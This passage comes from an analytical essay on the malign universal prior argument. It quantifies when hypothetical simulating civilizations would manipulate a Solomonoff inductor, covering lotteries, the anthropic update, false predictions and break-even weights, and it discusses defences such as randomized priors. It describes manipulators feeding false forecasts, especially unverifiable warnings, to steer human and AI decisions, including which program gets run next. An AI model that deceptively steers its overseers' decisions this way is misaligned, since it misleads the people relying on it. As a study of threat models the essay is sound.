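The ledger counts each site as ordinary matter, which is probably wrong for the place where the universe began. Xu expects the manipulators to favour channels that don't damage other things they value. Because they have several short rules to choose from, they may find a site nobody minds losing. If Cohen is right that the output reflects the most complex features of their society, they can't choose a site this way, and what they give up has little to do with planets or operations.

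### Making the attempt with a probability of 1%

Christiano suggested a way to reduce the price further. The civilization could make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, and in the other 99% of cases use everything for its ordinary purposes. Its expected spending falls by a factor of 100. Only 1% of its weight now belongs to programs in which it tries, so it loses

$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits,}$$

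which Christiano rounds to 7. If it tries with a probability of one in 1,000, it loses about 10. He doubted that a civilization would actually waste the 7 bits, but thought the option showed how little the attempt need cost.

The saving is worthwhile only when the manipulators have more weight than they need. In the next table, the full effort takes 1% of their resources, and they start with 1,000 times the weight of the intended model.

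| Probability of trying | Bits lost | Expected share of resources | Weight relative to the intended model | Manipulators' share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10^{-2}$ | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1/2 | 1 | $5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 500 | 99.8% |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | $10^{-4}$ | 10 | 91% |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | 50% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 20 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.001 | 0.1% |

If the civilization carries out the manipulation with a probability of 1%, it keeps 91% of its influence over the prediction and spends, on average, a hundredth of the resources. At a probability of one in a million, it saves nearly all of the resources but has almost no influence.

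A lottery reduces only the average amount of resources the civilization spends. The programs in which the civilization goes ahead still have to contain the full effort, so a lottery can't help with a simulation that needs six times its total resources, as simulating the Earth's atmosphere for a year would. If the full effort takes only one ten-millionth of its resources, the civilization gives up 7 bits to save almost nothing.

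If only one civilization in 1,000 would ever adopt the plan, the manipulators lose the same 10 bits even without a lottery. Cohen accepted the arithmetic but warned against treating 10 bits as negligible, since rival programs may differ in length by no more than that.

Xu proposes lotteries for a different purpose, to stop rival manipulators from cancelling each other out. If 100 universes have equal influence and want different things, each could act with 1% probability and get a hundredth of the available resources on average. Xu expects them to stick to the lottery for the reasons behind functional decision theory, in which agents choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do.

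Independent draws would reduce spending but would not stop the universes from cancelling out each other's influence. The universal prior adds up the programs for every outcome of every draw, so all 100 universes would still influence the same prediction, each with 1% of its former weight. They would do better with a fixed rule that assigns each decision to one universe. That universe would lose no bits on the decisions assigned to it, and the other 99 would spend nothing on them. Christiano likewise expects rivals to bargain early in their history and spend only enough to keep the manipulators as a group ahead of every other kind of program.

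### Would a rational civilization draw lots?

Cohen thought that Christiano was replacing rational behaviour with randomness. If influencing other universes makes up 1% of what a civilization values, Christiano gives it a 1% chance of acting as though it valued nothing else. Agents with goals don't normally behave like that. Cohen's example is a choice between a certain reward of 0.9 and a gamble that is equally likely to pay 0 or 1. A sensible player takes the 0.9 instead of tossing a coin and, on heads, acting as though the gamble were sure to pay 1. Randomizing can be a good strategy for a player who will learn from the results, but the manipulators never learn anything.

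He also objected to the way the concessions accumulate. Each time he pointed out that a step was unreasonable for the civilization, Christiano could answer that it took only a few more bits to suppose that the civilization did it anyway. After enough such steps, those added bits explain most of what the civilization does, and its goals explain very little.

Christiano answered that he was not predicting a lottery. The manipulators could randomize, but since they choose the best strategy they can find, they should do at least as well as they would by randomizing. Cohen replied that if the output rule is unknowable, even their best strategy achieves almost nothing, and randomizing can't do better.

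Both arguments are valid within their limits, and which of them matters depends on whether the manipulators can find a channel. But Christiano's lower bound is on how well the manipulators do by their own standards, not on their weight. A civilization that values its computing highly enough may do best by doing nothing. It then does at least as well as it would by randomizing, but its weight at the target is zero. The 7-bit figure therefore applies only to civilizations that prefer a 1% attempt to none.

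Christiano's case that a lottery can be worthwhile is stronger than Cohen's case against it. The inductor makes one prediction from all the programs together, including those in which the civilization won the draw and spent the resources. Its decision is the same whichever way the draw went in any one program, so a civilization that spent nothing gets the same influence as one that spent the full amount. Cohen compared the lottery to buying a \$100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%, which costs \$1 on average but gets the buyer the shoes only one time in 100. He concluded that a mixture of two policies is never worth more than the better of the two. This holds for shoes because only a buyer who pays gets to wear them. In the table, a 1% lottery keeps 91% of the prediction, rather than the roughly 1% expected from the comparison with shoes.

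Christiano says this requires the inductor's beliefs to depend on the civilization's policy, for example because the civilization commits itself early, because its choices are predictable, or because the inductor can simulate it. An inductor that actually adds up all programs meets this condition automatically. One that only reasons about the prior has to work out the policy correctly, including the odds. If it can't, Christiano says, the manipulators can't influence it.

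He also acknowledged that the loss of weight could matter if other manipulators were competing for the same prediction, or if some program other than the intended model had much more weight. Cohen's direct program is the obvious candidate for that other program. The manipulators were at best 3 to 10 bits ahead of it, so a 1% lottery would leave them between about 4 bits behind and 3 bits ahead.

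## How much influence over a decision the effort buys

In return for this effort, the manipulators get a chance to change what people in another universe do. Their expected gain from one target is the product of three quantities:

$$G = W \times d \times R,$$

where $W$ is the manipulators' weight when the decision falls due, $d$ is the chance that a changed prediction changes the decision, and $R$ is the amount of resources the decision controls. Suppose they hold half the weight, the people outside have a 20% chance of acting differently because of the prediction, and the decision directs $10^{60}$ operations of computing. These invented figures give an expected gain of $10^{59}$ operations.

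### From weight to prediction

Suppose the intended model gives some event a probability of 1%, and the manipulators want the people outside to expect it, so they assign it 99%. If no other programs matter, the inductor's prediction is the weighted average, $0.99W + 0.01(1-W)$.

| Manipulators' weight | Their lead over the intended model | Predicted probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −6.6 bits | 2% |
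| 10% | −3.2 bits | 11% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 90% | 3.2 bits | 89% |
| 99% | 6.6 bits | 98% |

A change of about 13 bits in program length takes the manipulators from almost no influence to almost complete control. The estimates of program length in this dispute differ by far more than that, so the manipulators probably have either nearly all the weight or nearly none at any given target.

The effect of a given weight depends on how people use the prediction. If they draw an answer at random according to the predicted probabilities, the manipulators' answer comes up with probability $W$, and the product above is exact. If they act only when the probability passes a threshold, $W$ should be replaced by 1 if the manipulators can reach the threshold and by 0 if they can't. A shipping company that cancels a voyage when the chance of a storm reaches 10% would respond to manipulators with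 9.2% of the weight, while one that waits for 90% would respond only to manipulators with 90.8%.

People who ask for the single most probable answer can be easier to influence than people who sample one. Suppose the inductor predicts a long written answer, and the intended model considers a million answers equally likely. Manipulators with 1% of the weight put all of it on one answer, which then has a probability of about 1%, while each of the others has about one in a million. If the people outside sample an answer according to these probabilities, they get the manipulators' answer about one time in 100, but they get it every time if they take the most probable one.

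The weight $W$ includes only manipulators who want the same answer. Two groups of equal weight that push in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Weight falls exponentially with program length, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives as a reason to expect one group to dominate. Civilizations with different values may also care about different decisions.

### The anthropic update

The manipulators can start with a small weight. Christiano guessed that programs containing civilizations that try to control the output have more than one part in a million or a billion of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting. These civilizations then gain more weight, called the anthropic update, by concentrating on the inductors they care about.

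Let $\lambda(x)$ be the probability that the universal prior gives to a record $x$. Let $f$ be the fraction of that probability on records the manipulators care about, meaning those that feed important decisions and belong to inductors whose language gives the manipulators' universe a short description. The manipulators ignore all other records and write each record of this kind with probability $\lambda(x)/f$. Suppose their programs start with a share $w_0$ of the weight, and the rest of the prior predicts according to $\lambda$. Once an inductor of the right kind has recorded $x$, the odds in the manipulators' favour are

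$$\frac{W}{1-W} = \frac{w_0\,\lambda(x)/f}{(1-w_0)\,\lambda(x)} = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0} \times \frac{1}{f}.$$

The probability of the record cancels, so the anthropic update is $\log_2(1/f)$ bits whichever of these records it is.

Xu's guesses from the search for targets (one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in 1,000) put $f$ between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-12}$, which gives an update of about 30 to 40 bits. The next table shows the manipulators' weight after the update.

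| Manipulators' starting share | After a 30-bit update | After a 40-bit update |
|---|---|---|
| one in $10^6$ | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| one in $10^9$ | 50% | 99.9% |
| one in $10^{12}$ | 0.1% | 50% |

The first two rows are Christiano's guesses. Under Cohen's revised estimate of 81 bits for their program, the manipulators would be about 41 bits behind even after the larger update.

Multiplying Xu's two factors assumes they are independent. If the universes where the most important decisions occur mostly use one popular language, a civilization favoured by that language gets a smaller update than the product suggests, but finds more targets.

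Xu's figures may also be too low, because they count only decisions that somebody makes with a universal prior. Most records a program could print are not used in any decision. One supporter of Christiano's argument supposed that one record in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which makes the update about 50 bits. A critic answered that if a record is widely useful to predict, there should be a simple reason why, and a program could use that reason to find the record without any civilization. The supporter replied that a camera guiding a robot's decisions is more important than other places on Earth, but no simpler.

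The reply seems right about the intended model, which has to locate the camera by its physical position and can't use the camera's importance to find it. But it doesn't refute the critic's larger point, because Cohen's direct program is an attempt to use that importance without involving a civilization.

The manipulators have this advantage only because, as Wyeth pointed out in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the universal prior doesn't favour the observations of decision makers. If an inductor's builders could restrict its prior to such observations, the intended model would gain most of the same bits.

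### Does knowing the language help?

Of the 30 to 40 bits in Xu's estimate, 20 to 30 come from the choice of language and 10 from the importance of the decision. In *Clarifying The Malignity of the Universal Prior* (January 2020, according to *Malign Prior Arguments*), the LessWrong user interstice called the language part the "lexical update" and at first doubted that it existed.

Suppose the inductor uses a language B and people elsewhere use many others. The manipulators can guess B from their own physics, like the inhabitants of Christiano's story who recognized a Turing machine. A program that finds important inductors directly would have to include a description of B.

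The objection was that manipulators from a universe that is simple in B would care mostly about universes that are also simple in B. Suppose that the inductor's universe is simple in another language, A, and that describing A in B takes 30 bits. Then only about one such civilization in a billion would care about the inductor's universe. This loss of about 30 bits would roughly cancel the 30 bits the manipulators save by knowing the inductor's language.

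If interstice had been right, the anthropic update would be 10 bits instead of 40 on Xu's figures. Manipulators who started with a millionth of the weight would then end up with about 0.1% of it instead of nearly all of it.

Christiano replied that the inductor also measures the intended model's length in B. If describing the inductor's universe in B takes 30 extra bits, the intended model's program is also 30 bits longer, so the manipulators lose nothing relative to it. He could not see any program whose behaviour would depend on A.

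Interstice then restated the argument and accepted the update. Suppose that a short program can list important inductors if it is given two languages, the one that determines which universes matter and the one the inductors use. The direct program has to contain both. Specifying manipulators who care about the right universes takes about as many bits as writing down the first language, but the manipulators get the second from their own physics. With an invented length of 30 bits for each language, the direct program needs 60 bits and the manipulators need 30.

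The restated argument supports the 20 to 30 bits if the direct program has no shortcut for referring to the language it is written in. Christiano and Cohen left open whether such a shortcut exists when they disagreed about how long an interpreter has to be.

Neth notes that universal priors based on different languages converge as the data accumulate. The choice of language can still matter, because convergence limits only the priors' total difference over the whole series. Like the limit on the inductor's total loss, this allows a false prediction at a decisive moment.

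### Why accurate manipulators gain weight

Christiano put the case for a large weight in another way, using the score that an inductor gives each program. When a program assigns probability $r(x)$ to a record $x$ that then appears, its weight is multiplied by $r(x)$, so $\log_2 r(x)$ is its score in bits. Let $q(x)$ be the true frequency with which the record $x$ appears among important decisions, counting more important ones more heavily. Then no distribution $r$ has a higher average score than $q$ itself:

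$$\sum_x q(x)\log_2 r(x) \le \sum_x q(x)\log_2 q(x).$$

The proof uses the fact that $\ln y$ is never greater than $y-1$. The left side minus the right side is the average of $\log_2 (r(x)/q(x))$, which is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{r(x)}{q(x)}-1\right) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\sum_x r(x) - \sum_x q(x)\right) \le 0,$$

because $q$ adds up to 1 and $r$ adds up to at most 1.

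Manipulators who write out records according to $q$ therefore gain weight, on average, against the rest of the prior taken as a single predictor. Suppose there are four kinds of record, which appear in 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of important decisions, and the rest of the prior gives each kind 25%. The manipulators gain 1 bit on the most common kind, gain nothing on the next, and lose 1 bit on each of the two rarest, so they gain a quarter of a bit on average.

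If $q$ is the universal prior restricted to the records that manipulators care about, the average gain is exactly $\log_2(1/f)$, as before, so the log-score argument adds no weight beyond the anthropic update. It does show that no other way of choosing records gives manipulators a higher average gain.

The gain is only an average, so at a target with an unusual history the manipulators lose weight even if they know $q$ perfectly. If they only estimate $q$, their average gain shrinks by the average logarithm of the ratio of the true frequencies to their estimates. Misjudging the general statistics loses them only a few bits, but 50 coin tosses that only the intended model predicts would lose them more bits than the whole update gains on Xu's figures.

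### Steiner's comparison

Charlie Steiner tried to determine the weight by comparing descriptions piece by piece, in a post that *Malign Prior Arguments* dates to August 2022. He initially expected the manipulators to lose, because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple worlds to manipulate them. After the comparison, he was about 85% confident that he had been wrong.

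The data he wants to explain are what one person senses over a lifetime, about $10^{16}$ bits at $10^7$ bits a second for 80 years. As in Xu's comparison, the intended model simulates the whole universe and then picks out the person, because listing the state of the Earth's $10^{51}$ or so electrons would take far too many bits.

| What the program has to specify | Intended model | Manipulators' program |
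|---|---|---|
| A universe | perhaps a few hundred bits | about the same |
| How to read the data | up to a few thousand bits for a simple computer, about $10^8$ for a human | probably a little shorter |
| Which record to print | one among all similar observers in the universe | one among everyone who uses the prior |

Most of the difference is in the last row. If $A$ is the number of similar observers and $N$ is the number who use the prior, the manipulators save about $\log_2(A/N)$ bits. If there are $10^{24}$ similar observers (an invented figure), the manipulators save about 80 bits when only one observer uses the prior and about 40 bits when $10^{12}$ do. If all of them use it, the manipulators save nothing, and Steiner thinks an inductor's predictions would then probably be safe. He makes an exception for anyone whose use is distinctive, such as the first person in a universe to use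 the prior for a momentous decision, because the manipulators can specify that person in few bits.

Steiner's ratio is the anthropic update with $N/A$ in place of $f$. His comparison supports a high weight only if uses of the prior are rare. This is in tension with the manipulators wanting many targets, although rare uses can still be numerous in a large universe.

Readers disputed the size of the quantities Steiner compared. One pointed out that naming a single location in the observable universe takes only a few hundred bits. There are about $10^{185}$ Planck volumes and $10^{62}$ Planck times, so the location takes about 615 bits and the moment about 206. Steiner answered that this works for a classical universe, but that in a quantum universe the program must also specify which branch of the wavefunction it is reading, which he thought could take $10^8$ bits.

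But the extra length needed to specify a branch mostly does not help the manipulators. If people in a million branches use the prior, each with slightly different random events in the record, the manipulators have to specify the branch too. They save bits only on branches where nobody uses the prior. The same reader doubted that a universe with enough accessible computing could have a short description. Steiner answered that a very short program can run every possible program in turn. The reader objected that this takes exponentially longer, and that the computing has to finish before the manipulators' output begins.

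### Spreading the influence over many targets

Manipulators who copy the distribution of important records divide their weight among those records, so they lose $\log_2 N$ bits at each of $N$ equally important records. With a trillion records, they lose about 40 bits at each.

The anthropic update already allows for spreading over the trillion records, so subtracting these 40 bits from it would count them twice. Suppose there are $10^{24}$ possible records and $10^{12}$ are worth influencing. The intended model needs 80 bits to pick out one record, and the manipulators need 40. The update is the 40-bit difference.

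The division does affect how many targets the manipulators should choose. Let $O$ be the odds they would have against the intended model at a target if they wrote only that target's record. If they spread over $N$ equal targets, the odds at each fall to $O/N$ and their share of each prediction is $O/(O+N)$. Their total influence, measured in whole decisions, is

$$\frac{N \times O}{O+N}.$$

This total rises with every extra target but never exceeds $O$. With odds of 1,000 to 1, it behaves as follows.

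| Targets | Share of the prediction at each | Total influence, in whole decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| 100 | 91% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 999 |

The last row assumes that people draw answers at random from the prediction. If they act on an answer only when its probability is above 50%, a share of 0.1% achieves nothing, and the manipulators do best with slightly fewer than 1,000 targets.

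Spreading across more targets can't help manipulators who start behind. If their odds at a single target are one in 1,000, their total influence stays below a thousandth of a decision however many targets they add. Christiano accepted this in his exchange with Cohen. If the easiest channel for manipulators to control is simpler to specify than "an important prediction", they control every important prediction. If it isn't, they might capture a few predictions, but only a tiny fraction unless the contest were very close.

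Manipulators also can't avoid this division by concentrating on some of the candidates, unless all the civilizations agree on which targets deserve more attention, for example because those decisions control more resources. Cohen considered a civilization that concentrates on 1% of the candidates. It gains 7 bits at each of them, but a given inductor then has a 99% chance of being left alone. If different civilizations choose different sets, those that choose this inductor have only 1% of the manipulators' weight, which cancels the 7-bit gain.

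### The price of a false prediction

Christiano described a deliberate deviation as giving up some of the manipulators' measure, or weight, to gain influence. If all their programs deviate together and the sensor then records the true bit, they lose all their weight in the inductor predicting that data stream. Their weight in other inductors is unaffected, because each inductor conditions only on its own data.

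They can keep a reserve by having only some of their programs deviate, using chance events in their universe to decide which. Suppose the intended model gives a false event a probability of zero and the deviating programs raise the inductor's prediction to $p$. Once the event fails to happen, the surviving programs have a fraction $1-p$ of the former total weight. The manipulators have therefore spent

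$$\log_2\frac{1}{1-p} \text{ bits}$$

of the total, which is also the inductor's loss on that prediction. The intended model always survives, so these losses can never add up to more than $\log_2(1/W_I)$, where $W_I$ is its share of the weight before the first deviation.

With odds of 1,000 to 1, the manipulators have about 10 bits to spend:

| Probability they give the false event | Bits spent each time | Number of times they can do it |
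|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1 |

The civilization therefore has limited influence over any one data stream, and even a large initial lead runs out quickly if each false prediction has to be convincing. A lead of 40 bits would allow 12 false predictions, each made with 90% confidence. The civilization would normally save its influence for the decision that controls the most resources, if it can tell in advance which one that will be.

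The manipulators may lose nothing if nobody checks the prediction. Suppose people ask the inductor whether a new kind of power plant would explode, and the manipulators give a 99% probability that it would. If people cancel the plant, the sensor never records how it would have behaved, and the manipulators keep their weight. Falsely warning against an action is therefore safe, but falsely encouraging one is not, because people who take the action find out what happens. Manipulators who want to stop things could deviate many times, as long as people heed the warnings.

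Christiano suspected that a fraction of the manipulators would never deviate from accurate predictions, and Xu speculates that some might value good predictions for their own sake. Their programs add weight to the true continuation. In *Clarifying Consequentialists in the Solomonoff Prior* (July 2018), Vlad Mikulik thought it unclear whether programs that promote the true continuation would outweigh those that promote a false one. A small honest fraction makes little difference. If 10% of the manipulators' weight stays honest, the rest can still raise the predicted probability of a false continuation to almost 90%.

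### Whether anyone acts on the prediction

Even complete control of a prediction achieves nothing if the people who receive it ignore it, which they are most likely to do when following it would mean doing something outlandish. In a discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a reader doubted that any argument about simulators could persuade him to stab his family, since people give more weight to concrete things than to abstract hypotheticals. Kosoy replied that surgeons cut people open for their own good, and that someone very confident that stabbing his family would send them to heaven and refusing would send them to hell might see it the same way. The reader answered that he could hardly imagine being more than 95% confident in such an argument.

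He suggested that an AI system should stop and ask whenever a plan seems good in some respects and awful in others. Kosoy objected that a system that stops at every small conflict would never do anything. Kosoy added that if designers allow some margin, the manipulators' hypotheses could exceed it, because they explain so many bits that the true hypothesis leaves unexplained.

The manipulators can avoid this resistance by aiming for a smaller change. A forecast that makes one of two ordinary options look slightly better would attract no suspicion, so $d$ might be close to 1 when the decision is already finely balanced. But fewer resources may depend on such a choice, because two reasonable options often lead to similar results.

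A decision-maker can also deliberately discount the manipulators. Suppose she gives 99.9% probability to being inside their simulation and 0.1% to being outside it. If her choice affects a million times as much outside, the outside case counts for about 1,000 times as much in her decision, and she should act as though the intended model were true. The manipulators then have almost no influence, even though their simulation has nearly all the probability. This defence requires her to know what she values and to separate the simulation hypotheses from the rest. It gives less protection to an AI system that is still learning its goals by observing people, since manipulators could distort those observations.

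### What the decision controls

The resources at stake vary far more than $d$, which can't exceed 1. One of Xu's examples, which he calls contrived, is the decision about which program to write and run next. Manipulators who control the answer could have people run a program with the manipulators' values, or even one that contains the manipulators. The gain then includes whatever the program later acquires, which could be far more than people meant to risk.

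His largest example is a last resort that Christiano suggested for a desperate humanity: extract a utility function (a complete ranking of outcomes) from the universal prior and let it control the entire future. Here $R$ is everything the civilization could ever reach, which is $10^{69}$ operations if it has the same computing power as the one in the worked example. Manipulators with 2% of the weight and a 20% chance of changing the result would then expect to gain $4 \times 10^{66}$ operations. That is about 40 million times the gain in the example at the start of this section, where their weight was 25 times higher.

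Even if the manipulators win, they might not get the full gain. Xu notes that if civilizations in different universes can bargain without communicating, each acting on what it expects the others to do, the resulting utility function might contain some fraction of human values. Any share that goes to others reduces the manipulators' $R$.

Xu also considers whether manipulators who take over one universe could use its resources to influence inductors elsewhere, with each new universe adding its own programs to their weight. He thinks the effect might be strong or might be zero, but that it wouldn't raise their relative influence very much, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length. If they captured 1,000 universes, each with a description 20 bits longer than that of their own, and all the other steps were equally hard, their weight would increase by only about 0.1%.

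The number of targets depends on whether anyone makes decisions with a universal prior. Mikulik thought hardly anyone would use it in its true form, except perhaps an AI system that reasons about it abstractly and is naive enough not to worry about manipulation. Steiner considers the effect a curiosity for a similar reason. A civilization that agrees with them would expect $R$ to be zero almost everywhere.

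## When the gain exceeds the cost

If nobody makes decisions with a universal prior, the attempt gains nothing, however little it costs. A civilization that expects some such decisions can compare the gain with the cost directly. Let $s$ be the share of its resources that it would spend and $V$ the value of everything it owns. For each target $i$, let $W_i$, $d_i$ and $R_i$ be the three factors of the gain: the manipulators' weight, the chance that a changed prediction changes the decision, and the resources the decision controls. The attempt is worthwhile when

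$$sV < \sum_i W_i\, d_i\, R_i.$$

Both sides have to use the same unit. For the worked civilization, $V$ is $10^{69}$ operations. If it cares only half as much about an operation in the inductor's universe as about one at home, it should halve $R_i$. Dividing by $V$ turns $R_i$ into the stakes, $r_i = R_i/V$, which measure what the decision controls as a multiple of everything the civilization owns. For a single target, the condition becomes

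$$W > \frac{s}{d\,r}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even weight. If the effort takes 1% of the civilization's resources, the chance of changing the decision is 20%, and the decision controls a tenth as many resources as the civilization has, the manipulators need at least half the weight.

### Why the channel's odds count only once

The manipulators don't know which feature of their universe a program reads, and may choose the wrong one. $W$ already includes that chance, so they shouldn't reduce the expected gain for it again.

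Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programs containing a civilization together start with $2^{30}$ times the weight of the intended model, and that one in $2^{20}$ of them, by weight, reads the channel the civilization uses. The others print something that doesn't match the record, so the inductor discards them. The manipulators are left with $2^{10}$ times the intended model's weight, or 99.9% of the prediction. An inhabitant could still correctly say that the program running this universe has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reading the channel. But the $2^{10}$ already includes that factor, and multiplying the gain by it again would give the civilization control of a millionth of a decision, when it actually controls almost all of one.

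The inductor adds up all the programs, so it doesn't matter which one an inhabitant is in. The inhabitants of all these programs also make the same choice, because the programs compute the same universe and differ only in what they print. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes a passage from Christiano's original argument that counts the channel once. In that passage, the manipulators weight each target by its importance to them, multiplied by the fraction of the prior that belongs to their universe and channel.

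Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* assigns the manipulators a penalty of 40 bits, later 25, for having to guess the channel correctly. It also argues that they know too little to have much reason to act. Christiano replied that they don't care about one particular machine, since they live in infinitely many of them and want to raise the total weight of those that print the right record. His reply seems right, unless the civilization cares only about what its own program prints, in which case it has no reason to influence an inductor that sums over all programs.

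The weight $W$ does not account for other uncertainties. For example, the manipulators may not know whether a program that searches for beacons is shorter than Cohen's direct program. Christiano separates this doubt from the manipulators' uncertainty about which machine they are in. They should allow for it once, by averaging $W$ over the possibilities. If they think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that they have nearly all the weight, and that otherwise they have none, the average is about $10^{-9}$.

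### Approximate histories

Suppose that neuron-level histories are accurate enough, and that the civilization counts only its computing. Finding 1,000 targets by brute force takes $10^{51}$ operations, so $s$ is $10^{-18}$. With a 20% chance of changing the decision and stakes equal to everything the civilization owns, the break-even weight is

$$\frac{10^{-18}}{0.2 \times 1} = 5 \times 10^{-18}.$$

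The manipulators can be 57 bits behind their strongest rival and still expect to gain. On Cohen's revised estimate they are 51 bits behind the direct program, which gives them a weight of about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ and an expected gain about 90 times the cost. On his original estimate they are 66 bits behind, and the expected gain is less than 1% of the cost.

If building channels and keeping their sites clear also takes a millionth of the civilization's resources, the computing becomes negligible, because the channels take $10^{12}$ times as many resources. This assumed figure is ten times the total in the earlier ledger and amounts to giving up 10,000 planet-sized computers. The break-even weight rises by the same factor of $10^{12}$, to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the manipulators can be at most about 18 bits behind. Cohen's 51 bits far exceed that limit, but the 5 to 12 bits that remain when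 Cohen's figures are combined with a search for beacons are within it.

Any estimate of the research or simulation needed could be wrong by a factor of a billion without affecting this second result. But a tenfold error in the size of the sites would change the break-even weight by a factor of ten.

These tiny weights are enough only if people respond to the prediction in proportion, for example by drawing an answer at random from it. If they act only when a probability reaches 10%, manipulators with a weight of $10^{-10}$ achieve nothing. The break-even weight is then the smallest chance of passing the threshold that justifies trying. A civilization that counts only the cost of its computing should go ahead if it thinks there is at least one chance in $2 \times 10^{17}$ that it is far enough ahead to pass. If it also counts the cost of the channels, it needs one chance in 200,000. Many people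 would refuse to spend anything on a chance of one in $10^{17}$, whatever the prize, and a civilization might too.

The stakes matter as much as the cost:

| What the decision controls, relative to the civilization's resources | Break-even weight, computing only | Break-even weight, with channels |
|---|---|---|
| a million times as much | $5 \times 10^{-24}$ | $5 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| the same | $5 \times 10^{-18}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
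| a thousandth | $5 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.5% |
| a millionth | $5 \times 10^{-12}$ | impossible with one target |
| a billionth | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ | impossible with one target |

The earlier example of a decision that controls $10^{60}$ operations belongs in the last row. The expected gain for manipulators with half the weight was $10^{59}$ operations. That is 100 million times what they spend if they count only computing, but a ten-thousandth of what they spend if they also build the channels.

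Manipulators who are well ahead can make up for low stakes by serving many targets. With odds of 1,000 to 1, they can spread over 1,000 targets and control the equivalent of 500 decisions. If each decision controls a millionth of what they own, they expect to gain $500 \times 0.2 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-4}$ of their resources, a hundred times the cost of the channels. If each controls a billionth instead, they expect to lose nine tenths of what they spend. Returns also fall when many other civilizations make the same attempt, although Christiano expects newcomers to keep joining until manipulators hold most of the weight.

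A civilization whose program is shorter than the intended model can also save resources by acting with a low probability. Christiano argued that if the program is $X$ bits shorter, a critic who thinks the intended model will dominate has to explain why the civilization wouldn't act even with probability $2^{-X}$. With a lead of 20 bits, a civilization that would use a millionth of its resources by acting uses an expected $10^{-12}$ of them if it acts with that probability, and its program still has half the weight. It would then break even on a decision that controls resources worth only about $10^{-11}$ of its own. If it acted with certainty, the decision would have to control 500,000 times as much.

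### Exact histories and very large universes

In the third case, only an exact simulation can reproduce the inductor's record. By Lloyd's estimate, this takes at least $10^{120}$ operations, which is $10^{51}$ times the budget of the civilization in the worked example, so that civilization can't make the attempt however high the stakes are. A civilization with a budget of $10^{140}$ operations could run the simulation with $10^{-20}$ of its resources, a hundredth of the share in the first case. Christiano suggested that attention from such civilizations may be enough if some of their inhabitants care about small universes.

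The budget determines whether the simulation is possible, but for a civilization that values every operation equally, it has no effect on whether the simulation is worthwhile. If $C$ is the number of operations the attempt takes and $B$ is the budget, then $s = C/B$ and $r = R/B$. The $B$ cancels, leaving

$$C < W\,d\,R.$$

Suppose manipulation takes $C = 10^{120}$ operations and gives complete control of the prediction, which has a 20% chance of changing the decision. For the civilization to break even, the target must control at least $5 \times 10^{120}$ operations. A world as rich as the civilization in the worked example has only $10^{69}$. Even a decision that controlled as many operations as the inductor's universe has performed since its beginning would return, on average, only a fifth of the operations used.

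More targets don't solve this, because decisions in one universe share the same resources and targets in other universes need exact simulations of their own. The attempt could still be worthwhile if the inductor's universe has a future far longer than its past and its inhabitants can use most of that future for computing.

Christiano's condition that the inhabitants care about small universes must therefore hold very strongly. The civilization with $10^{140}$ operations must value an operation in the inductor's universe at least $5 \times 10^{51}$ times as much as one at home. This could be a reasonable preference, since someone might want every universe to contain some music but see no value in a second copy of the same symphony at home. If the civilization values the fate of the inductor's universe as much as that of its own, the stakes are 1 and the break-even weight is $5 \times 10^{-20}$.

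A civilization could also value simpler universes more. For this preference to make manipulation worthwhile, the inductor's universe would need a description about 172 bits shorter than the civilization's own. But if the description is also that much shorter in the inductor's language, the intended model starts with the same 172-bit advantage. To overcome it, the manipulators would need a much shorter rule for finding their channel than the intended model needs for finding its camera.

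Not every large universe has to contain such people. In the earlier example, approximate simulations lost 50 bits, and the civilizations able to run exact ones made up 1% of the manipulators by weight, a loss of about 7 bits. If only one in a million of those civilizations would use $10^{120}$ operations on a small universe, exact simulation loses another 20 bits. The total loss is then 27 bits, so the civilizations willing to run exact simulations still have far more weight than those that approximate. Approximation would be the better method only if fewer than about one in $10^{13}$ were willing.

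The $10^{-20}$ figure covers only one exact run. If the inductor's universe is deterministic and the manipulators have to search for it by brute force, they need $10^{12}$ exact runs for each target they keep. This takes $10^{132}$ operations, or $10^{-8}$ of the larger budget. If they value the two universes equally, the break-even weight rises to $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

The share of resources needed for channels may not shrink with size either. If a program picks at random among the interesting structures in a universe, the manipulators need their messages to make up a certain fraction of those structures. A universe with $10^{71}$ times as much computing may also have $10^{71}$ times as many structures, so the manipulators would have to devote about the same share of their resources to channels as before. For a civilization this large, that share could easily exceed the $10^{-20}$ needed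 for computing.

### Choosing the prior by chance

An inductor's builders can make manipulation less worthwhile. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes one way, a randomized prior, in which the builders use precise historical data to choose the inductor's programming language so that manipulators can't predict it.

The builders' choice of language reduces the manipulators' weight without changing their costs. If the builders choose among a billion languages, the manipulators' anthropic update shrinks by 30 bits. Manipulators who start with a millionth of the weight then end up with about 0.1% of it instead of nearly all.

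Xu hopes that civilizations will then stop caring about the decision, but the break-even weights suggest that some would carry on. A weight of 0.1% is 200 times the break-even weight when the channels take a millionth of the civilization's resources and the stakes equal everything it owns. Civilizations that started with a billionth of the weight would end up with a millionth, which is too little to justify building channels but more than enough to justify the computing.

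The manipulators can recover the 30 bits by working out the history exactly and reading off the language. They then keep their weight but need the computing power for an exact simulation, so the randomized prior moves them from the first case to the third.

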